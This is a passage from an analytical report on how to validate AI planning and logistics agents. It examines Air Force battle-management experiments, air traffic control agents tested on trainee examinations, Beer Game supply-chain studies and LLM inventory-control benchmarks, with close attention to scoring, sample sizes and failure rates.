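The number of solutions is harder to interpret. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 each, and a battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read the options for one target. The tools ranked their solutions by the commander's intent, so people would probably look only at the top few. If 90 of the 300 can't work but rank near the bottom, they do little harm. An unworkable plan in first place is much worse, and an agent that acts alone would carry it out. The officials gave no separate score for the top-ranked solutions.

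Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, and Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors take more expertise to catch. Claude gave the example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. A resupply agent would make a similar mistake if it chose the right trucks and loads but sent them through a ford after three days of rain. Claude blamed the errors in the plans on the short development time, which left no room for "checks and balances".

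### What a single correction could repair

Ohlund also said that a single algorithm fix would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. If the tool made 100 recommendations and 30 were invalid, the fix would have had to make more than 20 of those 30 valid, or delete at least 23 of them, leaving 70 valid and at most seven invalid. Either way, at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations must have had something in common.

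A missing check would fit this pattern. A tool that ignores cloud will make the same mistake for every target under cloud, and one new rule could prevent all of them. The constructed brigade's agent had a similar fault when it read the weight of an empty tanker. Correcting how it reads the table would fix every bridge crossing. Thirty unrelated misjudgments about how much risk a commander would accept would be harder to fix.

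The common cause may also have been in the data. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, which suggested that the Air Force could organise its data better. If a tool misread one type of message, changing its code might fix the problem only until the message format changed.

The improvement to 90 per cent was a projection. Ohlund said the fix "would have" had this effect, and neither DefenseScoop nor the Department of War reports a second run. Like an amendment to the brigade's policy, the fix could have side effects. If the tool stopped choosing infrared weapons in cloudy weather, it might instead pick an aircraft that already had another mission, or find no weapon.

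### DASH 3 and the missing details

DASH 3, in September 2025, moved from choosing a weapon to planning a whole course of action. A government call for proposals listed on BidNet Direct, a public tender website, appears to belong to this experiment. The call describes software that starts with a weapon system already matched to an effect, works out what other actions must support it, and plans where every participant ends up afterwards.

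Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists some of them: planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Rerouting aircraft is the closest to logistics. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

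*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time and routes. The best system's plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid. The human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met the same standard. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce. But 3 per cent of the best system's plans still failed, so a tool can apparently produce bad plans without hallucinating.

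Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, does not name the people who judged the plans or define "viable". She also omits how many plans they judged, whether they knew which came from software, and how the other six teams scored. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force did the evaluation. No known technical report gives these details. Unless the judges were blinded, as MYCIN's evaluators were, they may have favoured one side without realising it. Removing names from the plans might not have hidden their source, because a plan with every fuel figure filled in looks different from one a crew wrote in a hurry.

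The precision of these scores also depends on how many plans were scored. A score of 97 per cent could mean 32 viable plans out of 33, or 5,820 out of 6,000. With 32 out of 33, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 84 to almost 100 per cent, assuming the plans are independent. The human score may be even less certain, because a crew that needs 19 minutes per plan finishes only three an hour, so the 48 per cent may come from a few dozen plans. If it was 12 out of 25, the interval would run from about 28 to 69 per cent. The machine's score would still be clearly higher, but by an uncertain margin.

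Thousands of plans, like repeated runs of one scenario, would not remove the uncertainty if they came from only a few problems.

The percentage of plans that are viable also differs from the percentage of problems solved, because a commander needs only one good plan per problem, provided that someone can tell which it is. If a crew offers three plans for each problem, and each has an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, the crew will have at least one viable plan for 86 per cent of the problems (1 − 0.52^3). The real figure would probably be lower, because a crew that misunderstands a problem is likely to get all three plans wrong.

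### Picking the best of seven

The 97 per cent is the best system's score, and the highest of several scores tends to overstate how good that system is. If seven systems each produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time, and judges rated 30 independent plans from each, the highest score would average about 93 per cent, because some systems would score above 85 per cent by luck.

With 3,000 independent plans from each system, luck would add less than one percentage point to the winner's score. The Air Force has not said how many plans each system produced, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 97 per cent is due to selection. The winner may well have been better than its rivals, but its score doesn't represent AI planning tools in general. Comparing the best machine with all the human crews together is also unfair, since the best crew presumably did better than 48 per cent.

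A unit choosing between several logistics agents can avoid this problem by using one set of scenarios to choose an agent and another to measure its performance. It should also publish the scores of the agents it rejected. If six agents score about 60 per cent and one scores 97, the unit is relying on whatever sets that agent apart and should find out what that is.

Human preparation seems to explain part of the result in DASH 3. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company with the best tool "had normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives into a form its software could use. This is legitimate engineering, but it means the score measures the software and the preparation together. A brigade whose stock reports arrive in five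 formats would have to do the same work every day, or pay someone to do it, before it could expect a similar result.

### Crews outside their normal training

The human score of 48 per cent came from conditions unlike the crews' normal jobs, so it does not show how often they produce workable plans in those jobs. Ohlund said the experiment took the operators "outside of their comfort zone" and gave them one hour for problems that involved several branches of the armed forces. Most had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To keep the experiment unclassified, the organisers replaced the Air Force crews' usual networks and performance data with approximations. They also deliberately put the crews under stress, and people forgot or misremembered what they had read in the briefing.

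There is a case for testing people this way. The Air Force wants to know how crews and software will perform in a war involving every service, which would be stressful and unfamiliar. The software had not seen the data before either. The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether crews or software can better absorb 20 pages of new information and plan under pressure, and in that case the software's perfect memory is a real advantage.

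A unit validating a logistics agent, by contrast, usually wants to know whether the agent decides as well as experienced logisticians do at their own work. If a tanker sergeant had an hour to plan a resupply by sea using unfamiliar tables, his score would mostly reflect his lack of practice. An agent could easily outscore him and still be worse than he is at supplying the brigade by road.

The organisers could separate these effects by also giving the same crews familiar problems. Suppose the crews produced viable plans 90 per cent of the time on ordinary air missions and 48 per cent on the mixed ones, while the software scored 97 per cent on both. The software would then help mainly in unfamiliar situations. If the crews scored 48 per cent on ordinary missions too, their poor planning would be a more serious problem for the Air Force than the choice of software, and they would be a poor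 reference for judging it.

### Viable plans that a unit would reject

A viable plan can work, but it isn't necessarily the plan a unit should choose. The Air Force's model makes a similar distinction. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with which actions are "possible, permissible and desirable", and its examples include resupply as well as targeting. A rating of viable in DASH 3 may have meant only that a plan was possible, or that it was both possible and permissible.

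For example, suppose a damaged runway forces a squadron to land elsewhere. One airfield has a long enough runway and enough fuel, so a plan to land there is viable. But if landing there would use up fuel that another unit needs for a rescue mission the next morning, the squadron's commander might prefer a more distant airfield. A judge who looked only at runway length and fuel would pass both plans. In the brigade's fuel scenario, sending everything to the tanks and sending everything to the river are both viable, so someone reading only the viability ratings could not tell which plan the commander would accept.

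The operators treated the tools' plans as drafts. One lieutenant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build from. She was describing how complete those plans were, not the share of plans that passed. An officer can finish an incomplete plan before using it, but a logistics agent with authority to act would carry it out as it stood. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

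### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of the planning steps, using tools from different companies, in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended ways to deal with a target, a second matched weapons to it, and a third built the full course of action. When tools are linked, an early mistake can carry through to the end, and testing each tool separately can miss this risk. If each tool were right 97 per cent of the time, and no later tool or person caught an error, all three would be right about 91 per cent of the time. Over 13 such steps the figure would fall to about 67 per cent.

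Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who tested the software's logic and gave feedback to developers sitting behind them. The number and quality of the plans rose in the second week. Such close feedback is a good way to improve software, but people who have spent a week helping to build a tool can no longer judge it independently.

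One captain said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool it could do five or six in that time. The team also had a week's practice, which may account for some of the improvement. The organisers could check this by having the team do a few new tasks without the tool at the end. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026), and neither account gives a viability score.

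Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that veteran operators designed the scenarios to include geography, logistics and changes in the rules of engagement. Software compared the crews' baseline runs with their runs using the companies' tools and showed the results immediately. This could allow a much better comparison, but the article includes no figures from it.

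Ohlund said the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems in which crews must weigh trade-offs and there is "no perfect answer". Such problems may have several viable plans that conflict, so the judges will need something like the brigade panel's acceptable sets.

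## An air traffic control agent tested on trainee controllers' exercises

The Air Force has not published how its judges decided that a plan was viable. British law, by contrast, sets a written standard for what a trainee air traffic controller must be able to do, and researchers have begun to test AI agents on the trainees' exercises.

The agents come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the UK's leading air traffic management provider), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Agent Mallard, which works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Its developers want it to support controllers rather than replace them. Its job is somewhat like dispatching convoys, since an instruction to one aircraft can interfere with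 several others.

### How Mallard picks an instruction

Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Mallard repeats the same cycle every few seconds.

1. It draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft in its sector (the block of airspace it controls) and for those due within 15 minutes, as if they had the sky to themselves.
2. It runs all the plans forward for up to an hour in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the airspace. It also tries them with different winds, slow pilots, and a 15-minute radio failure in which every aircraft carries on with its last instruction.
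3. If two aircraft come too close, it takes the earliest such conflict and classifies it by the aircraft's headings, speeds, and whether they are level, climbing or descending.
4. It looks up a ranked list of standard remedies for that type of conflict and writes the first one into both aircraft's plans.
5. It simulates the whole sector again. If the remedy causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to fix that too, up to a limit of three changes. If it can't, it undoes the last change and tries the next remedy on the list.
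6. It accepts the first plan that keeps everyone apart, even if a better one exists, and issues each instruction when the aircraft reach the right positions.

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height. Mallard can move each to its left, into lanes 3.5 nautical miles either side of the route's centre line, which puts them 7 miles apart. The navigation standard keeps each aircraft within 1 mile of its lane, so they stay at least 5 miles apart. They return to the centre line once they have passed each other rather than at a fixed time, so a headwind that delays one of them doesn't bring them back too early.

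If no combination of remedies works, Mallard sends the two aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts the human controllers. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests.

The limit of three changes keeps the search manageable. With five remedies to try at each step, Mallard simulates at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 altered plans, whereas a limit of six would allow 19,530. But in the published algorithm every solved conflict uses one change, so Mallard would apparently fail if four unrelated conflicts arose in the same hour, even if each had an easy remedy. Kent and colleagues chose the limit during testing and note that it could be higher.

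### Machine Basic Training

The exercises come from the five-month course that NATS gives all its new trainees. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain how they adapted the course for software, helped by 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. They call the result Machine Basic Training.

Trainees on the course work through about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional sector, Medway. Each lasts around half an hour and has its own assessment criteria. The early exercises contain simple conflicts, and later ones have several at once, so solving one may create another. Developers can run these practice exercises as often as they like, but the examination exercises stay hidden from both developers and trainees.

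In the examination, an agent controls traffic in three half-hour simulations while an instructor watches. The instructor grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination (which includes handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height) on a four-point scale and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. Assessors usually forgive a small isolated error but not a repeated one, and an agent must be satisfactory in all four competencies to pass.

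Moving an examination exercise to another simulator can change what it tests. If two aircraft are supposed to come into conflict and one climbs slightly too fast, the conflict may disappear. Carvell and colleagues therefore replayed trainees' instructions in the digital twin and compared the flight paths with those from the college's simulator. In each of the three examination exercises, at least 92 per cent of the aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their original paths, and the researchers checked the others by hand.

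They also tested how consistently instructors grade. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between instructors' grades was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ranked the runs identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The instructors were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. Their agreement was well above chance but still left room for a good deal of disagreement, so it makes sense that one instructor's grade doesn't decide the result.

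### What the agents have done so far

Mallard has not taken the examination. Kent and colleagues showed controllers and instructors its logic and some example scenarios. The controllers said the logic broadly matched their own reasoning, though they suggested several changes to the ranking. This is weak evidence, because the list of remedies already drew on controllers' expertise, and the researchers presented the agent's logic without first collecting independent answers.

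The developers then ran Mallard on "a small subset" of the exercises, with isolated conflicts. It could detect the conflicts and resolve them without causing new ones. Kent and colleagues call the result an initial indication and do not report the number of exercises, a success rate or grades.

The researchers had not yet done the rest of the evaluation when they wrote. They plan to run the whole course, test Mallard on realistic traffic, and measure fuel use, delay and computing time. Instructors would formally compare its solutions with those of human controllers on matched scenarios. Mallard relies on lanes that the researchers added to the training sector, so if it does better than a controller who has to steer aircraft without them, the lanes may be the reason. Kent and colleagues also replace controlling with interpretability in their list of the four things the examination will assess.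 Unless instructors grade controlling too, Mallard's results won't be fully comparable with those of other agents.

Two other Bluebird agents have taken the examination. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient flight paths.

| Agent and date of test | Competencies rated satisfactory | Competencies rated unsatisfactory |
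|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The assessors reported that neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the legal minimum, so a computer that only counted breaches of that minimum would have given both full marks. Both still failed, because trainees have to *ensure* separation, meaning the aircraft must stay apart even if the controller never speaks again. If one aircraft needs to climb through another's height, for example, a controller can ensure separation by stopping it 1,000 feet below the other until they have passed, but not by clearing it all the way up because they will probably miss each other. In Hawk's runs, the assessor found six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

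Hawk's improvement between January and August is harder to judge. Its developers used the first reports to revise it, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier. But Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three examination exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones again, and some of the gain may be specific to them. Three runs are also very few, and by the formula the constructed brigade used for its 80 routine cases, three runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent, even if the exercises had been a random sample.

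The group's later work is broadly consistent with its earlier findings. For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers comment aloud as they watched Hawk and Falcon, with a display that marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account. The display helped them find mistakes. Hawk, for instance, treated one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots as a concern, although the gap was closing by only a mile every five minutes. The controllers frequently judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. From these preliminary findings, Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a transparent, safe agent if it doesn't meet their professional standards.

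No later results for Mallard appear to have been published. The magazine Aerospace America reported that the project also planned an experiment for 2026 in which an agent would receive live data on real traffic, but those results do not seem to have been published either.

### A syllabus and a file of past incidents

Course designers decide what each exercise will test, so if an agent fails an exercise about one aircraft catching up with another, its developers know roughly which skill is missing. A real incident often mixes several difficulties. A syllabus also covers ordinary skills that seldom lead to an incident report. It is written by people who didn't build the agent, and NATS can trace the objectives of this one back to the regulations. Trainees attempt the same exercises, so the testers can compare the agent's results with theirs.

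However, an exercise contains only the difficulties that somebody thought of. Medway's designers intended every aircraft to be able to reach its agreed height, but in real traffic some may not. Past incidents really happened, and they include events that surprised the experts, along with the wrong reports and local peculiarities that made those events hard to handle.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* that Bluebird's simulator represents both real British airspace and the artificial sectors used in training, so it can run both kinds of test. A brigade could also combine artificial exercises with historical cases. The first exercise might involve one battalion and one open road. The next could add a second battalion that needs the same tankers, and a later one could also close a road. If the agent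 fails the first exercise, the panel has no reason to spend time testing it on historical edge cases.

### What a pass would leave open

An examination for people can be short because examiners already know a lot about people. A trainee who can separate two aircraft at 33,000 feet can presumably do it at 35,000, but software might fail at 35,000 because of one wrong entry in a table. An examination for software therefore has to include some cases that would be pointless to give a trainee.

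Machine Basic Training also leaves out some of what trainees do. Of the listed performance criteria, 39 are in scope, three are partly in scope and 22 are out of scope. An agent doesn't have to speak clearly or check that a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. It can send several instructions at once, while a controller on the radio has to give them one at a time. Testers can also switch off the wind. There are practical reasons for these differences, but they mean an agent can pass by doing less than a trainee must.

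Unlike a trainee, Mallard checks its plans in the same digital twin that is used to examine it. If the twin makes a certain type of aircraft climb too fast, Mallard will rely on that climb rate, and its plan will still work in the examination. An instructor might notice, but the safest remedy is to run some exercises in a different simulator. The constructed brigade could make the same mistake by scoring its agent with the table of road times that the agent used to plan its routes.

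*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study written for discussion, uses a hypothetical scenario to describe a different failure. A learning agent passes Machine Basic Training and starts advising a controller on live traffic. The agent trained on complete data, but the live feed may contain a radar gap or an outdated flight plan, which could make its advice unreliable without any obvious sign. A trainee might also miss an outdated flight plan, but would probably notice if an aircraft vanished from the screen. Because the scenario is hypothetical, it is a reason to test for such failures rather than evidence that they occur.

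The examination is still useful, mainly because a failure shows that an agent is not ready. Hawk does not meet the safety standard for beginners, so it is not ready for real traffic, whatever the differences between people and machines. A pass would be much weaker evidence of readiness, as it is for people. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), based on observations of two British operations rooms, reports that controllers must train and qualify separately for each sector. They must then control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Experienced colleagues also work more cautiously and formally with someone who has only just qualified.

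### From aircraft to fuel trucks

The separation minimum in Medway is the same in every exercise, so an instructor can call a plan unsafe without knowing the purpose of the flights. Supply has few such standards beyond the hard limits. In the fuel example, the right delivery changed once a reserve company could cover the river crossing. Each exercise for a logistics agent would therefore have to state the commander's priority, and some should come in pairs that differ only in that priority.

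A brigade also has no equivalent of the certified assessor. NATS's instructors teach the same course under the same regulations, yet their grades correlated at only 0.59. Logisticians from different units, who have to weigh one battalion's needs against another's, will probably agree less.

The idea of ensuring safety transfers better to logistics. Suppose the brigade's agent sends two tankers to a road junction and intends to tell the drivers there which battalion needs the fuel more. If the enemy jams the radios, the tankers wait at the junction and neither battalion gets fuel. It would be safer to order the drivers to continue to the northern battalion unless they hear otherwise. The two plans look equally good in a scenario with working radios, so the brigade should also run each plan with communications cut from the moment the trucks leave.

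## Supply-chain agents tested in simulation and retail replenishment

Air traffic instructors can grade an agent against written standards, but researchers who study commercial supply chains usually add up what an agent spends on storing goods and what it loses by running out. In a simulation, they can measure these costs for both people and software, as often as they want, without causing real shortages.

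### How the Beer Game works

Many of these studies use the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain. Each week the first three order cases of beer from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each week a firm pays 50 cents for every case it holds and a dollar for every case it owes a customer. The players share the goal of keeping the total cost low, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

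Suppose the public buys four cases a week, and then eight from week 5. Each firm orders what its customer has just ordered, plus the change in that customer's order since the week before, so that its reserve keeps pace with demand. If the sum is negative, the firm orders nothing and deducts that amount from later orders.

| Week | Public buys | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
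|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 68 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In week 5 the retailer orders eight cases to replace what it sold and four more for its reserve. The wholesaler can't tell that the extra four are a one-off. It sees demand rise from 4 to 12, so it orders 12 cases plus the increase of 8, for a total of 20. By week 8 the factory is brewing 68 cases, although customers still want only eight, and under the same rule it then brews nothing for five weeks.

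Supply-chain researchers call these growing swings the bullwhip effect. Players often make it worse by forgetting the beer they have ordered but not yet received and ordering it again. Military units that pad their orders when deliveries are uncertain can start similar swings.

### AI agents against student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in charge of each of the four firms. They compared the results with games played by more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Over 20 weeks the student teams' costs averaged 3,207. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142, a third less, but agents running on the older GPT-4o mini averaged 7,093. The cheapest agents used a very small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. When they could also see current public demand and had a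 spending limit, they averaged 652, which is 80 per cent below the students. (The paper's text calls this model Qwen-3 4B, but its table of 20-week results calls it Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.)

The students' average depends heavily on a few bad games. Four of the 11 games cost more than 4,700 each. The median team spent 1,735, and seven teams did better than GPT-5 mini's average. The best team spent 695.5, not much more than the best agents. Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth game, which cost 208,920, as an anomaly. Including it would have raised the human average above 20,000. GPT-5 mini therefore beat the student teams' average but not their median, and the size of its lead depends on how the most expensive games are treated.

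Long and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which students and supply-chain managers got comparable results in the Beer Game, so students are a reasonable substitute for managers playing the game. They are not a reasonable substitute for a fuel sergeant supplying her own brigade. The game has no roads, weather or familiar customers, so she could use little of what she knows in it.

The experiment also showed that extra information can make an agent worse. Costs fell for every model when the agents were given the current public demand. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini greatly, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. A unit should therefore test an agent with the same reports, in the same form, that it will receive in service.

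### The same game thirty times

To see how consistent the agents were, Long and colleagues ran each set through the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical demand and instructions. The table's third column gives the standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) as a percentage of the average.

| Players | Average cost | Variation | Most expensive game |
|---|---|---|---|
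| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |
| Student teams (six games) | about 6,240 | about 90% | 14,755 |

The student figures come from the individual results in the paper, which leave out one game that cost 79,878.5. The paper reports an average of 6,739, but the six games it lists average about 6,239. The students' costs varied more than the agents' did, but each game had different students, whereas GPT-5 mini's costs varied this much with the same agents in the same situation. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise found that teams of language models produce the bullwhip effect, but their orders vary much less than those in human experiments.

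An average can hide rare and expensive failures. Suppose one agent costs 1,200 in every game, while another costs 900 in 29 games out of 30 and 9,000 in the other. The second agent looks slightly better because its average cost is (29 × 900 + 9,000) / 30 = 1,170. A tester who plays a single game with it has a 97 per cent chance of missing the 9,000 result. The chance of seeing that result at least once is 16 per cent in five games, the number of runs the constructed brigade gave each scenario, and 64 per cent in thirty. A tester needs 89 games for a 95 per cent chance.

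A program can check most repeated runs against the acceptable sets, so they add little work for the panel. The brigade could run the highest-stakes scenarios a hundred times each. That would find occasional failures in them, but it would not lower the brigade's bound on the overall failure rate.

In the Beer Game, the differences between runs also grew over time and along the chain. The retailer's orders hardly varied from run to run, while the factory's varied a great deal. This happened even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents' inconsistency must have caused it. Long and colleagues call this effect the agent bullwhip.

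They also derive a minimum rate of growth from a simplified model. Each firm forecasts demand with a running average that gives weight λ to the latest order, and aims to have θ weeks of forecast demand in stock or on the way. Each further stage from the public then multiplies the variance caused by a firm's inconsistent decisions by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The factory is three stages above the retailer, so the variance from inconsistency in the retailer's orders is multiplied by at least 2.6³ ≈ 17.6 by the time it reaches the factory, and the standard deviation by about four. A logistics agent that is slightly erratic in a single scenario may therefore be very erratic after a week of decisions that build on each other, which is another reason to test it on whole days as well as isolated moments.

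### What made the agents steadier

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but it did not make the agents more consistent. They conclude that the models had no stable method for managing stock, so the most frequent answer often repeated the same mistakes, such as ignoring beer already on its way.

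Limiting each agent's spending to twice the total public demand worked much better. For Qwen-3 4B, this lowered the average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of the worst game by 45 per cent. The limit stops an agent from placing an enormous order when it runs out of stock. However, the researchers knew the total demand in advance, and a brigade doesn't know how much fuel next week's fighting will take. If the brigade sets the limit too low, the agent can't respond to a real emergency.

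Further training gave the lowest costs, reducing the average from 1,585 to 952. The researchers simulated groups of games with random demand and compared each order with those the same firm had placed in the same week of the other games. They then adjusted the model so that it was more likely to place orders that led to lower costs. All four firms used copies of one model, which learned from all their experience. During play, each copy saw only its own firm's stocks and orders.

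When the researchers instead trained four separate models, each on its own firm's costs, the results were worse than with no training. Long and colleagues attribute this to the loss of system-wide feedback. But their best shared model also learned from each firm's own costs, so pooling the four firms' experience may have mattered more. Either way, a brigade should be wary of a vendor that offers to train a separate agent on each battalion's shortages.

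The trained model was steadier in a demand pattern that differed from its training data, which is encouraging, but the test used only one such pattern, repeated 30 times. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how sensitive results can be to an agent's set-up. Its agents played only the retailer, while fixed equations ran the other firms. With DeepSeek-V3, having several copies of the model discuss each decision produced the lowest cost of nine methods, about 19,400. With GPT-4.1, the same method produced the highest cost, about 54,700. A validation result therefore applies only to the model and set-up tested.

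### A language model and a stock formula

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a simpler problem with far more cases. Each period, an agent decides how much of a single product to order. Of the 1,320 test instances, 720 use artificial demand and 600 use sales of 200 products from the clothing chain H&M. Orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or after a random delay, and in the random version a quarter never arrive.

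The researchers compared the models with a standard formula that calculates a target for the stock on hand and on the way:

target = (1 + L) × average demand + z × √(1 + L) × standard deviation of demand.

L is the delivery time in periods, and z rises with the cost of a missed sale. Suppose average demand is 100 with a standard deviation of 25, delivery takes four periods, and a missed sale costs four times as much as holding an item for a period. Then z is about 0.84, and the target is 500 + 47 = 547. If the shop has 430 items in stock or on the way, the formula gives an order of 117. It also caps each order, here at 141, to prevent sudden large purchases.

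The score is the agent's profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand without ever having anything left over, so 1 would be perfect. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the language model, the averages were:

| Method | All 1,320 instances | Random delays and lost orders |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Model estimates demand, formula sets the order | 0.501 | 0.218 |
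| Formula recommends, model sets the order | 0.538 | 0.385 |

The formula did badly when orders went missing because it counted them as still on the way. The language model could often infer that a late order would never come, and could use the product description and the date to predict that swimwear would sell in summer. But when artificial demand was stable and deliveries were predictable, the formula scored 0.802 and the model only 0.653, partly because the model mistook random variation for trends. A brigade therefore needs to test an agent in both disrupted and stable conditions, because an agent that handles disruption well may do worse than a simple formula when conditions are stable.

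Combining them did not help every model. GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 alone and in both combinations. The formula was also an easy baseline to beat because it assumed stable demand, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians could extend it to detect shifts and trends.

Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, also favour a division of labour. A language model asks a manager about the business and passes the answers to conventional optimisation software. Costs were 32.1 per cent lower than when GPT-4o made the decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o the exact figures did not help it significantly, which suggests that it was weak at calculating rather than at gathering information. The manager in these tests was another language model, trained to imitate vague and inconsistent human answers, so the result does not show how well the system would question a real manager.

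Baek and colleagues' most worrying result for a military unit is that Gemini 3 Flash on its own hardly changed its behaviour when priorities changed. They varied the cost of a missed sale from the same as holding an item for one period to 19 times as much. An agent should keep more stock when running out is more costly. The formula had stock left over in 47 per cent of periods at the low cost and 60 per cent at the high one. Gemini 3 Flash, which was given the costs, went from 74 to only 76 per cent.

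### Students with the final say

Baek and colleagues then ran a classroom experiment with 69 participants, who managed three of the H&M products. Each participant was meant to play once in each of three modes, and the experiment produced 187 results.

| Who set the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula, with no person | 0.376 |
| Language model advised by the formula, with no person | 0.482 |
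| Participant advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Participant advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from the participant every four periods | 0.464 |

Participants did best when they saw both recommendations and made the decision themselves. They often departed from the model's advice just after a jump in demand, and they ordered more when the model had not detected a lost delivery. Occasional guidance from a person did not help the model, which scored slightly lower with it than without, though the difference could be due to chance. Baek and colleagues note that a better way of giving guidance might help.

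Even the participants without the language model saw the formula's recommendation, so the experiment does not compare an AI agent with unaided people. It does not compare one with experts either, because nobody in the class had spent years ordering stock for these products, and their corrections needed common sense and attention rather than experience. The experiment is still good evidence that a person can improve a capable agent's decisions. Unit logisticians might improve them more because of their local knowledge, or less because of their habits, and only a test with the unit's own people could settle that.

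### A planning assistant at JD.com

Simulations don't show whether an agent will help a real business. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant in use at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer with more than ten million products. When a planner asks for, say, the computer department's November sales plan, the assistant looks up the department's usual procedure, breaks the job into steps, writes database queries and analysis code, and revises the steps as results come in. Once a plan is in force, another part of the system compares it with actual sales, looks for reasons for any difference, and recommends changes.

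The planners apparently still made the decisions, since they issued the requests and the paper describes the system as assisting staff with analysis and recommendations. The paper does not report how often planners rejected or altered a plan. By the earlier definition, the system is a logistics agent only in the loose sense of software that makes recommendations.

Qi and colleagues, a team of eight that includes five JD.com employees, report three improvements. The time spent on weekly data processing and analysis fell by about 40 per cent. The share of plans that were less than 5 per cent off rose by 22 per cent. Stock fulfilment, their measure of product availability, rose by about 2 to 3 per cent "relative to the previous level".

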